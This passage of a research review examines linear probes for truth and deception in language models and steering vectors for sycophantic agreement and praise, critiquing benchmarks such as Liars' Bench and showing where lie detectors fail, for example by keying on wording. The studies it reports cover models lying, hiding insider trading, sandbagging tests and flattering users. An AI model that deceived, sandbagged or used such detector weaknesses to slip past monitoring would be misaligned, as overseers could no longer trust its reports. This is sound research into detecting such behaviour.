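Pooled probes provide better evidence if researchers leave the test domain out of training. *The Confidence Manifold* reports such a test on questions with supplied right and wrong answers. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Probes trained on several datasets and tested on one left out of training reached 0.73 to 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models. If the probes had only summed unrelated signals, their scores would have stayed near 0.5.

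The gain did not extend to three GPT-2 models, which stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The averages exclude HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probes ranked answers backwards. Liu and colleagues had also found transfer to unseen tasks after training on dozens of datasets. Both results support a shared part in ordinary question answering, but neither involves sycophantic lies. The missing test is whether a probe trained on everything except sycophancy can detect those lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that reliable detection still requires sycophantic examples in the training data.

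### Removing shared directions in stages

To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues adapted INLP, the method that trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats. Their version works in stages:

1. Train probes on all domains together and remove their directions one at a time.
2. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
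3. Train new probes on each domain alone, using what remains.

The first pooled direction correctly classified 85 percent of logical statements and all the examples in a test about insider trading, with the other domains in between. Later pooled directions also worked across domains. After removal of the shared directions, most of the new probes did well in their own domain but no better than chance elsewhere. The main text gives the number of shared directions removed before the last stage as 14, and an appendix gives 21. Such counts are unreliable, so the exact number matters little.

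The last stage shows that each domain contains information that the others lack. Some of this information, such as a typical way of wording false statements about fiction, may be about the dataset rather than truth. Ying and colleagues mention this risk for model-written data.

The pooled directions are more ambiguous, because a general direction followed by specific ones can appear even if the domains share no signal. Suppose each of ten domains has its own signal, perpendicular to the others, that separates true from false statements by 4 standard deviations. Each signal also fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 in the other domains. The sum of the ten directions then has an AUROC of 0.81 in every domain. After that sum is removed, each domain's own probe still has an AUROC of 0.996 in its own domain but only 0.38 in the others.

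Several general directions could each be a sum of domain-specific signals. If each domain has five signals of its own, adding them across domains in five different ways can give five perpendicular sums. The staged procedure therefore gives better evidence for domain-specific signals than for a shared one.

### Erasing one kind of truth

Selective erasure goes further because it measures transfer. Ying and colleagues used LEACE, the one-step erasure method, to remove one kind of truth at a time. They then trained new probes on every domain and tested how well the probes transferred.

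Probes for the erased kind fell to chance accuracy, while probes for the other kinds remained nearly perfect in their own domains. But when those other probes were tested on one another's domains, some pairs still transferred well and others failed completely.

For example, suppose definitional, empirical, fictional and logical truth all share a direction $r$, definitional and empirical truth also share $q$, and each kind has a direction of its own. If erasing logical truth removes $r$, a definitional probe can still transfer to empirical truth through $q$. It can no longer transfer to fictional truth, but a new probe trained on fictional truth still works because fictional truth has its own direction.

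In practice, the single direction that LEACE removes would be a mixture of $r$ and the part specific to logical truth. If three kinds of truth each have equal shared and specific parts and a gap of 4 standard deviations, erasing the direction for one lowers the AUROC of transfer between the other two from 0.92 to 0.79. A complete failure of transfer therefore suggests that the two remaining kinds had little in common beyond the erased direction.

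Ying and colleagues looked for the smallest set of shared subspaces that would reproduce all the transfer scores, before and after erasure. The solution gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains, rather than to one shared by all or to those belonging to a single domain. This fits partial overlap, but the method favors widely shared subspaces because each subspace counts equally toward the size of the set, and one shared by more domains can explain more scores. The method also treats AUROCs as sums of contributions from each subspace, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

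The preference for sharing can't explain why the method didn't produce a single universal subspace, the solution that preference favors most. The erasure data rule out such a subspace, because erasing any one kind of truth would then have destroyed the signal for all the others. Partial overlap among the kinds of truth is therefore better supported than complete sharing or complete separation.

### Steering with general and specific directions

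Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's output. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. For each question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a multiple of a truth direction at layer 15 and measured how the gap between the two log-probabilities changed.

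The 14 domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These changes multiply the odds by 1.05 and 0.93. Even on questions where the model was already most confident, the changes were only about +0.10 and -0.11. Steering did almost nothing on questions where the model favored the wrong answer, so the domain-specific directions strengthened answers that were already right instead of correcting errors. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help show whether effects this small have anything to do with truth.

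The test also favors specific directions, because SimpleQA contains only factual questions and many of the specific directions came from factual datasets. The sycophancy direction did even worse than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction performed badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. A fairer comparison would steer the model in each domain with that domain's own direction, with directions from other domains, and with the general direction.

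The staged procedure can't test their explanation that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, because it removes the general direction before it looks for specific ones. The specific directions it finds are therefore perpendicular to the general direction, which can't be a sum of them. In the two-direction example, removing $u_1+u_2$ leaves $u_1-u_2$ as the "specific" direction for subdomain 1, so steering with it also pushes against $u_2$. Testing the explanation would require steering with $u_1$ and $u_2$ as found before any removal, then with their sum, on questions from both subdomains.

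## Deception detectors and kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues trained their probes on statements and replies they had labeled true or false, honest or dishonest. Another common method labels replies by the instruction the model received. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues asked a model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then put the same factual statement in its reply both times. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. The training data includes "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest", so the probe has to learn which instruction the model received.

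On new replies, this probe detected concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) with AUROCs above 0.96, although it had been trained on neither. This suggested that a model has one signal for deception, present both when it makes pretend claims about whales and when it hides a crime.

One headline result was that the probe reportedly caught 96 percent of lies in role-play scenarios at a threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary replies. A replication, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), found that the released code set this threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of each reply's average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73 percent. The error doesn't affect the AUROC figures above 0.96, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

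*Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims about misaligned AI, found that the probes also often raise false alarms on falsehoods that deceive nobody. It tested them on sarcasm, a "medieval peasant" with medieval beliefs, and a translator conveying someone else's deceptive line.

### Several kinds of lie in one benchmark

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on more kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, in seven datasets. A reply counts as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, so honest mistakes don't count. The benchmark defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie.

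The benchmark includes a probe trained on instruction pairs, which reads layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained a probe by the same recipe at layer 40, the middle of the model. These are the AUROCs on six of the datasets:

| Dataset | What the model lies about | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | What it is, such as human or AI | 1.00 | 0.97 |
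| Instructed deception | Facts, when told to lie | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Its use of inside information | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Answers to hazardous exam questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Whether a kind of lie gets a reversed score depends on the layer. Moving from layer 20 to layer 40 corrects the score for the knowledge report but reverses the one for insider trading. The reversed scores at layer 20 are therefore not proof that lies come in different kinds, although neither layer gives one direction that works in every case.

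Some of the labels may also be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the harm-pressure choice dataset, it disagreed with the key on 34 percent of the replies labeled as lies and 13 percent of those labeled honest. If all of those labels are wrong, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77, which makes the 0.68 at layer 40 look much better.

### Two thousand probes

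To find out what makes some deception probes better than others, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts in the replies, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the facts and 0.6 percent for the choice of tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair explained 71.0 percent.

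They conclude that such probes detect the intent to deceive and not the content of a reply. The method itself could explain the result equally well. It uses the instruction as the label, so changing the instruction changes what the probe learns, whether or not that has anything to do with intent. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied. In Gemma, the layers were 20, 25 and 31, and the Liars' Bench results suggest that a wider range could have given the layer a much larger share.

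To test whether different lies need different probes, Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and hoaxes. They also wrote 34 general pairs with varied wording. They tested the resulting probes in Gemma on ten datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
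| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The default probe's scores ranged from 0.984 on the convincing game to 0.374 on a dataset where the model is under pressure to deny known facts. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on that dataset. On sandbagging, the default probe had an AUROC of 0.518, far below what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for a larger model.

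The 0.797 overestimates what matched probes could do in practice, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing its score on the same data. If 16 probes were equally good and their measured AUROCs differed only through independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would still score about 0.05 above the true value on average. That would account for most of the 0.076 gap between the last two rows.

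When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the probe that performed best on one half also did best on the other 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance, so the choice of probe isn't only luck. But choosing this way requires labeled examples of that kind of lie, and anyone who has those can train a probe on them directly. Probes trained this way had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

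A fairer test decides in advance which probe should match each dataset. Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception, with prompts worded differently from the training instructions. The matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the default probe in 12 of 16. This is evidence that something specific to each type carries over to the new prompts. But the probes may be picking up the instructions, since the new datasets also told the model which kind of deception to commit. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the other probes also did well, which Natarajan and colleagues interpret as a sign of a shared signal.

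The number of distinct signals is probably well below 16. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.85 on average. The probes from seven control pairs, on subjects such as jokes and ignorance, formed a separate group.

In one example, a model plays a spokesperson for the aircraft maker Boeing and is told to protect the company's reputation. When a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes, the model tells the truth. The default probe flags this reply as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it responds to the expected answer, much like the probes that Jayabahu trained on games with an ally.

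### Lies that deny knowledge

In the knowledge-report dataset, a model gets a hazardous question and has to report only whether it knows the answer. It lies if it denies knowing an answer that it gives elsewhere. The benchmark's probe has an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Al Zami and colleagues found that one can do far better without reading any activations. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, as do 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every denial therefore catches 89.9 percent of the lies and wrongly flags 6.75 percent of the honest replies. Its AUROC is

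$$\frac{0.899 + (1 - 0.0675)}{2} = 0.916$$

The same arithmetic could explain the 0.12. A probe that gave all denials the same low score, true or false, would have an AUROC of 1 - 0.916, or 0.084. The benchmark's probe may simply score "I do not know" as honest because it sounds honest, whether or not it is true.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, interpret the reversal differently. They trained seven kinds of probe for Mistral Small 3.1, most of them on fabricated answers, and nearly all had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19 on the knowledge report. More flexible probes did no better. They conclude that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge as the inverse of a plain fabrication, but they did not check how much of the reversal comes from the wording of a denial.

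A high AUROC on this dataset is no more informative. Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions at layer 40 for comparison, and the middle 95 percent of their AUROCs extended up to 0.926. The layer 40 probe's 0.94 is barely above that range, because denials and other replies differ so much that many arbitrary directions separate them. The probe generally scored the dataset's 139 lies above its honest replies, but it flagged none of them because they all fell below the benchmark's threshold, which was set on ordinary conversations.

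### The same sentence as a lie and as the truth

Al Zami and colleagues held the wording fixed by keeping only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. A detector that uses only the wording has an AUROC of 0.5 on them.

They first tested directions based on role-play. The model plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. The direction is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. An extended version adds characters who deny knowledge they have, along with honest counterparts. Without training on lies, the extended direction averaged 0.90 over the benchmark's five main datasets in Llama, compared with 0.78 for the probe trained on instruction pairs at the same layer.

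Much of its success on the knowledge report came from wording. A direction built only from the new characters flagged 88 percent of the lies and 95 percent of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know. On the identical sentences, the role-play directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, within the random range, which went up to 0.733.

That edge is surprisingly high. If the lies and the honest denials did not differ at all, 95 percent of AUROCs for groups of this size would fall between about 0.42 and 0.58 by chance. The activations must therefore differ in ways that many directions pick up, probably because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, a difference the test does not control for. An AUROC of 0.72 would look like a modest success if compared only with 0.5.

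Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction that uses no lies. They took 60 questions that the model can answer, and 60 that nobody can answer because they concern unrecorded details of real places. After every question they wrote the same denial into the model's reply. The mean difference between the two groups gives a "knowledge" direction, which should reflect whether the model knows the answer. These are the AUROCs on identically worded replies, read at the middle layer of each model:

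| Model | Lies / honest | Top of random range | Instruction probe | Extended role-play | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | 0.733 | 0.779 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 494 / 729 | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | 0.584 | 0.543 | 0.518 | 0.602 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | 0.622 | 0.481 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

Gemma's replies share only their opening sentence, and 34 lies are too few to support firm conclusions. The knowledge direction beats the random range clearly in Llama and Mistral and narrowly in Qwen. In Llama, the ordinary instruction probe also beats the random range, by about as much. This is some evidence against the view that instruction probes respond only to wording, although the difference in questions could help both detectors.

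The knowledge direction is less useful elsewhere. In a fine-tuned version of Llama that knows the user's gender but denies it, the direction had an AUROC of 0.861, while the range for random directions reached 0.824. Its AUROC was 0.440 in the Mistral version and 0.277 on instructed lies in Gemma. A model can know a fact whether it lies about it or states it honestly, so there is no reason to expect this direction to distinguish the two cases.

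A linear probe could detect these denials even if the model had no representation of lying. Give each reply one point if the model knows the answer and one point if the reply denies it:

| Reply | Knows | Denies | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denial | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest claim to know | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest denial | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bluff (claims to know, but doesn't) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum perfectly separates false denials from honest replies, but it ranks a bluff, which is also a lie, as the most honest reply. A probe trained directly on the knowledge report has an AUROC of 0.97 in Llama, and it could be computing a similar sum. A probe can therefore detect one kind of lie well without having a general signal for lies.

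### Deception with and without an instruction

Most of these probes were trained on models that had been told to deceive, but a deployed model would more likely deceive without being told. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about it. Some prompts also included an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Others gave an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and a second language model judged whether the reply was honest.

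At layer 35, the mean difference vectors for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication (stating something false) and 0.44 for omission (leaving out something relevant). In the simple model of shared and specific parts, about half of the squared length is shared. Probes transferred well in both directions, but better from spontaneous to instructed deception:

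| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous replies | Instructed replies | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous replies | Spontaneous replies | 0.981 |
| End of instructed prompts | Spontaneous replies | 0.918 |

The probe in the last row was trained on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Luikham then tested it on replies to prompts that contained no instruction to deceive. The probe can't have memorized the words of deceptive replies, and it can't have been detecting an instruction to deceive in the test. This result is the best evidence here for a signal shared by different kinds of deception. However, Luikham reports the training position that transferred best, and a model may already be planning an evasive style by the end of the prompt.

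The part shared by instructed and spontaneous deception doesn't separate fabrication from omission. Probes trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty in instructed replies correctly classified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions, but over 99 percent of the honest replies.

Luikham also steered the model by subtracting these directions. Subtracting the instructed fabrication direction made 97 percent of spontaneously fabricated replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86 percent honest. Subtracting random directions made 35 percent honest, so a large part of the effect is not specific to the deception directions. These percentages come from the few scenarios that produced fabrications. The directions that steered best came from the end of the prompt, where the cosine between instructed and spontaneous deception was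 only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. The two fabrication directions therefore had similar effects even though they were nearly perpendicular.

Other results on spontaneous deception are worse. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested detectors on two Llama models. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on prompted deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. The overall AUROC for the 70B model was still 0.98, because only 122 of its 2,928 deceptive replies were spontaneous. A benchmark with this mix can give a detector a high score even if it does little better than chance on spontaneous deception, which matters more.

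### Several forms of lying, or none found

These results may mean that language models represent lying in several ways, so a probe for one form misses the others. They could also mean that the probes learned to detect instructions and wording instead of lying.

The second reading explains some of the most striking failures. A probe could get an AUROC of 0.12 on denied knowledge just by responding to certain phrases. Many datasets also use one system prompt for deceptive replies and another for honest ones, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the prompt. That may be why many published probes failed when von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers after the same role-play prompt.

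But wording and instructions don't explain everything. In Luikham's spontaneous examples, no instruction separates the honest replies from the deceptive ones. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes two conversations with a large Qwen model where the researchers wrote the same answer, "Yes.", to a follow-up question. The answer is true in one conversation and a lie in the other. The probe scored the lie higher than all 197 honest examples from that model, and the true answer lower than all 197 lies. This is a single example, and the text before the "Yes." differs between the two conversations.

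The case for several forms of lying is also weaker than the spread of scores suggests. Cooney and colleagues used prompts to make a Qwen model know a user's gender and deny knowing it. The instruction probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.68 on these denials, compared with 0.91 on a broad mix of prompted lies. Both tests used prompts, so the kind of lie seems to affect the score. But these lies are again denials of knowledge, with the same wording problem. Moustafa and colleagues found that training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together did not give the best result on any of four datasets. If all three shared a signal, a probe for it should have benefited from the variety, although a single linear probe can also do worse on a mixture because each part adds irrelevant variation.

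Some detector failures may involve no lie. Researchers often fine-tune a model to deny something and assume that it still believes the opposite. Cooney and colleagues checked an older model that other researchers had trained to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered indirectly, it assumed the user was male 23 percent of the time. If the model has no stable belief, its denial isn't clearly a lie, and a detector that doesn't flag it may be right. Cooney and colleagues also trained new models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. The instruction probe's AUROC still fell to 0.75 on these models, so doubtful beliefs can't explain all of the failures.

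The results suggest a partial common signal for cases where a model misleads someone about a fact in its context. The existing data can't show whether denying knowledge is a distinct form of lying or a combination of "knows" and "denies". A better experiment would use obscure questions that the model can't answer on its own. Half of the prompts would contain the answer and the other half an equally long answer to a different question, and the model's reply would always be "I do not know the answer." Each question would appear in both halves, so a probe couldn't identify the lie from the question or the reply. If a probe trained on fabrications still scored the false denials higher than the true ones, it would be detecting something that the two kinds of lie share.

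## Separate directions for agreement and praise in sycophancy

If two behaviors have separate causes inside a model, researchers should be able to steer each one without changing the other. A group at the University of Cincinnati tried this with sycophancy in September 2025, in work they have since revised. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) built on the result in *Sycophantic Praise*, where they developed a separate measure for excessive praise.

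### Three behaviors in one sum

Suppose a user says that 18 - 12 is 5 and asks what the model believes. The Cincinnati group calls it sycophantic agreement if the model also answers 5, and genuine agreement if the user instead says 6 and the model answers 6. A reply that first calls the question "truly insightful" contains sycophantic praise, whatever answer follows.

A model that gets 5 for 18 - 12 on its own isn't deferring when it agrees with a user who says 5. The group therefore asked each question neutrally first, and kept it only if the model answered correctly in at least 80 percent of 50 samples and gave the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one.

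Their nine datasets contain about 40,000 items. One consists of simple sums, and the others cover cities, Spanish words, comparisons of numbers and general claims, with negated versions of the city and Spanish statements. They wrote variants of each item in which the user is right or wrong and the model agrees or disagrees, with or without praise. To make the praise clearly excessive, they introduced the user as, for example, a mathematics professor at Caltech. Some replies contain an unflattering remark, such as "You are not exceptional", so that a praise vector can't simply reflect the presence of a remark or a positive word.

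The researchers computed a mean difference vector at the end of the reply for every behavior, dataset and layer. They then stacked each behavior's vectors from all the datasets and took the first singular direction as the behavior's leading direction. Comparing behaviors by their leading directions reduces the influence of features specific to any one subject.

### Angles and steering effects

In Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement have a cosine of about 0.99 in early layers. The cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the two directions partly realign in later layers. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stays below 0.2 in all layers. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, show the same pattern. In early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier recognized disagreement almost perfectly but distinguished the two kinds of agreement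 only 53 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent in late layers.

The group then steered with each vector and measured all three behaviors. They summarized the results with a selectivity ratio:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{change in the target behavior}}{\text{largest change in another behavior}}$$

If steering changes sycophantic agreement by 40 percentage points and the next most affected behavior by 2, the ratio is 20. These are averages over layers:

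| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

Each vector mainly changed the behavior it was meant to change. The exact ratios of intended effect to side effect are less informative, because they are averaged over layers, and one layer with almost no side effect can dominate the average. For example, ratios of 3, 3 and 60 average 22.

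Removing directions also suggested that the model represents these behaviors separately. When the researchers removed the directions for sycophantic agreement from the activations, the AUROC for detecting it fell to between 0.44 and 0.55. Praise remained detectable, as did genuine agreement in later layers.

They also tested Qwen3 30B on 2,451 more natural prompts based on TruthfulQA. In one, the user suspects that there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. Without steering, 49.8 percent of the replies agreed with misinformation and 6.2 percent agreed with a true claim. Subtracting the sycophantic agreement vector lowered these shares by 4.5 and 0.2 points, and adding it raised them by 2.9 and 0.1 points. The group reports a selectivity of 25.7, but genuine agreement started much lower, so it could not fall by as many points. Subtraction removed 9 percent of the original sycophantic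 agreement and 3 percent of the original genuine agreement, a ratio of about 3. The vector for genuine agreement was less selective even in percentage points. Adding it raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. The praise vector barely changed either kind of agreement.

### Why selective steering is better evidence than angles

Changing the prompt format can make two vectors for the same behavior nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular vectors can also have the same effect, as Luikham found for deception and other researchers have found for refusal. Selective steering avoids both problems because it compares the vectors' effects instead of the angle between them.

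*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses a test from cognitive science called double dissociation. The best evidence that two processes are distinct is that each can fail while the other stays intact. Showing this in only one direction isn't enough. Suppose a single variable, the wish to please, controls both agreement and praise, but agreement is ten times as sensitive to it. A small change in that variable would then change agreement and barely affect praise, so the two would look separate. But any vector that works through this variable must change agreement ten times as much as praise. A second vector that changes praise much more than agreement therefore rules out the single variable, unless agreement is already so common or so rare that it can't change.

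Baez and colleagues applied the test within sycophantic agreement. They compared models that give in on facts with models that drop a neutral stance to endorse the user's opinion. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the vectors for the two had a cosine of 0.84, and each steered both behaviors about equally well. In Llama 3.1 8B the cosine was -0.11, but the separation was incomplete:

| Vector used in Llama 3.1 8B | Range of factual sycophancy (points) | Range of opinion sycophancy (points) |
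|---|---|---|
| Factual | 22 | 19 |
| Opinion | 11 | 59 |

The factual vector changed opinion sycophancy almost as much as it changed factual sycophancy, though the opinion vector had a much larger effect on opinion sycophancy. A cosine near zero between the two vectors would have suggested a much cleaner split. Whether the split exists at all depends on the model.

Being able to read a difference from activations is even weaker evidence of separate concepts. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma 2 personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Probes separated the three perfectly from layer 14 on, which is unsurprising because each persona had its own system prompt, although probes also reached 96.7 percent accuracy when only the situation suggested the motive. All three kinds of agreement shared a dominant direction, and removing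 the directions specific to one kind changed the model's output less than 7 percent as much as ablating the whole layer did.

Even a double dissociation doesn't show that two behaviors rely on separate components. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the same attention heads write the directions for sycophancy and for lying. In five models, these heads also write agreement with opinions, but along a perpendicular direction. Steering with one direction could therefore change one behavior and not the other, even though the same components produce both.

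### Agreement and correctness as an alternative

The Cincinnati group distinguished the two kinds of agreement by whether the answer is correct. A model with separate features for agreement and correctness could produce much of their result without a feature for sycophancy.

Let $A$ be the difference between agreeing and disagreeing replies, and $T$ the difference between correct and incorrect answers. When the user is wrong, the agreeing reply is incorrect and the disagreeing reply is correct, so subtracting the second from the first gives $A - T$. When the user is right, the same subtraction gives $A + T$. If $A$ and $T$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these two vectors is $(|A|^2 - |T|^2)/(|A|^2 + |T|^2)$, the same formula as for affirmative and negated statements. A cosine of 0.99 means $|T|^2$ is about half a percent of $|A|^2$, and a cosine of 0.07 means it is 87 percent. The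 directions would therefore separate in the middle layers if the model represents early that the reply repeats the user's answer and only later whether that answer is right.

The same two features can make steering selective. Suppose adding $A$ raises the log-odds of agreeing by 1, and adding $T$ raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1:

| Vector added | Effect on agreement when the user is wrong | When the user is right |
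|---|---|---|
| $A - T$ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 - 1 = 0 |
| $A + T$ | 1 - 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Each vector changes one kind of agreement without changing the other. The removal results also fit, because removing $A - T$ leaves $A + T$ unchanged when $A$ and $T$ have equal lengths. So selective steering rules out a single agreement variable, but the two variables it reveals need not be "sycophantic agreement" and "genuine agreement".

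Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, in effect steered with $A$ alone. He built a vector from agreeing and disagreeing activations in Llama 3 8B, without separating the cases by correctness, and used it to reduce agreement. Agreement fell by 89 percent on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, and by 14 percent on correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. The starting rates were similar. The two kinds of agreement lay in fairly distinct subspaces, but the vector overlapped about equally with both, so the angles explain neither the drop on correct statements nor why it was so much smaller. Perhaps steering changes a model's preferences more easily than its factual knowledge.

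Some evidence counts against the two-feature account. If $A$ and $T$ are equally long, $A - T$ should have a cosine of -0.71 with the truth direction. But Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found little overlap between their sycophancy direction and known "truthful" directions, and factual truth probes largely fail to detect sycophantic lies. The account could still be correct if the model represents the correctness of its own answer differently from the truth of a plain statement.

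A third answer would help settle this question, because researchers could then estimate $T$ and $A$ separately. Suppose the user says that 18 - 12 is 5. Comparing the replies 6 and 7 would estimate $T$, because both disagree with the user but only 6 is correct. Comparing 5 and 7 would estimate $A$, because both are incorrect but only 5 agrees with the user. Researchers could also add the sycophantic agreement vector when the user has stated no answer. The model should make more errors if the vector contains $-T$, but the vector should have little effect if it is specific to deference.

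### Praise from written phrases

Praise separates from agreement more cleanly in the measurements, partly because of how the data was built. The researchers inserted praise as a separate sentence, independently of the answer. A common tendency to please might drive both praise and agreement in the models' own replies, but this method removes any such link from the data used to build the vectors.

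The steering test only partly supports a link between the praise vector and flattery. To measure praise, the group had the model complete "you are" with an adjective and used a classifier to rate the result as negative, neutral or positive. A vector that favors kind adjectives would score well even if it had little to do with when a model flatters someone. The low side effects do show that such a vector can leave agreement largely unchanged.

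The experiments also treated all praise as sycophantic, with no separate category for genuine praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues later pointed out that the same compliment can suit a five-year-old who solves a sum and be excessive for an engineer. They scored praise against the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9 percent of its replies about moral reasoning but in only 0.3 percent of those about chemistry. The original vectors come from sums and facts, where models seem to flatter least. Vectors built from praise that models themselves produce when discussing moral questions would be a harder test of whether praise and agreement are separate.

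### Dimensions in human ratings

Sycophancy can also be divided by what people see in the replies, though even experts disagree about which behaviors count. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors and found poor agreement between individual ratings, with a reliability of 0.18 out of a perfect 1. They also note that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic on a benchmark of social validation.

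In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (March 2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues used factor analysis to look for dimensions in ordinary people's ratings. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between questionnaire items. If one factor reproduces the correlations about as well as several do, the items measure a single dimension.

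Across three studies, 877 participants read a conversation between a person and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Rehani and colleagues reduced 30 items to eight, which formed three factors:

- Uncritical Agreement: the chatbot supports the user's viewpoint and doesn't disagree or question assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flatters excessively and seems eager to please.
- Excitement: it seems enthusiastic about the conversation.

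In the third study, a one-factor model fit significantly worse than a three-factor model. But the three factors correlated at 0.44 to 0.58, and a general factor accounted for about 61 percent of the variance in total scores. People's ratings therefore support both a common dimension and distinct parts. The split between agreement and flattery resembles the Cincinnati group's, but the scale can't separate sycophantic from genuine agreement, because it is deliberately designed not to assess whether the user is right.

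Some of the common dimension probably comes from how the conversations were set up. In the second and third studies, Rehani and colleagues instructed one chatbot to be agreeable and flattering and another to challenge the user. This makes agreement and flattery rise together even if nothing else connects them. Based on the published averages and spreads, the difference between the chatbots alone would produce an estimated correlation between the two scores of about 0.50 in the second study and 0.30 in the third. The actual correlations were 0.61 and 0.49.

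Factors in ratings therefore need not match directions in activations. Two independent directions look like one factor if they always change together in the chosen conversations. Conversely, one direction could make a model both agree and flatter, and readers would still tell the two apart because agreement and flattery use different words. The wording of the items also matters, since the two reversed items, about disagreeing and questioning, correlated more strongly than their shared factor could explain.

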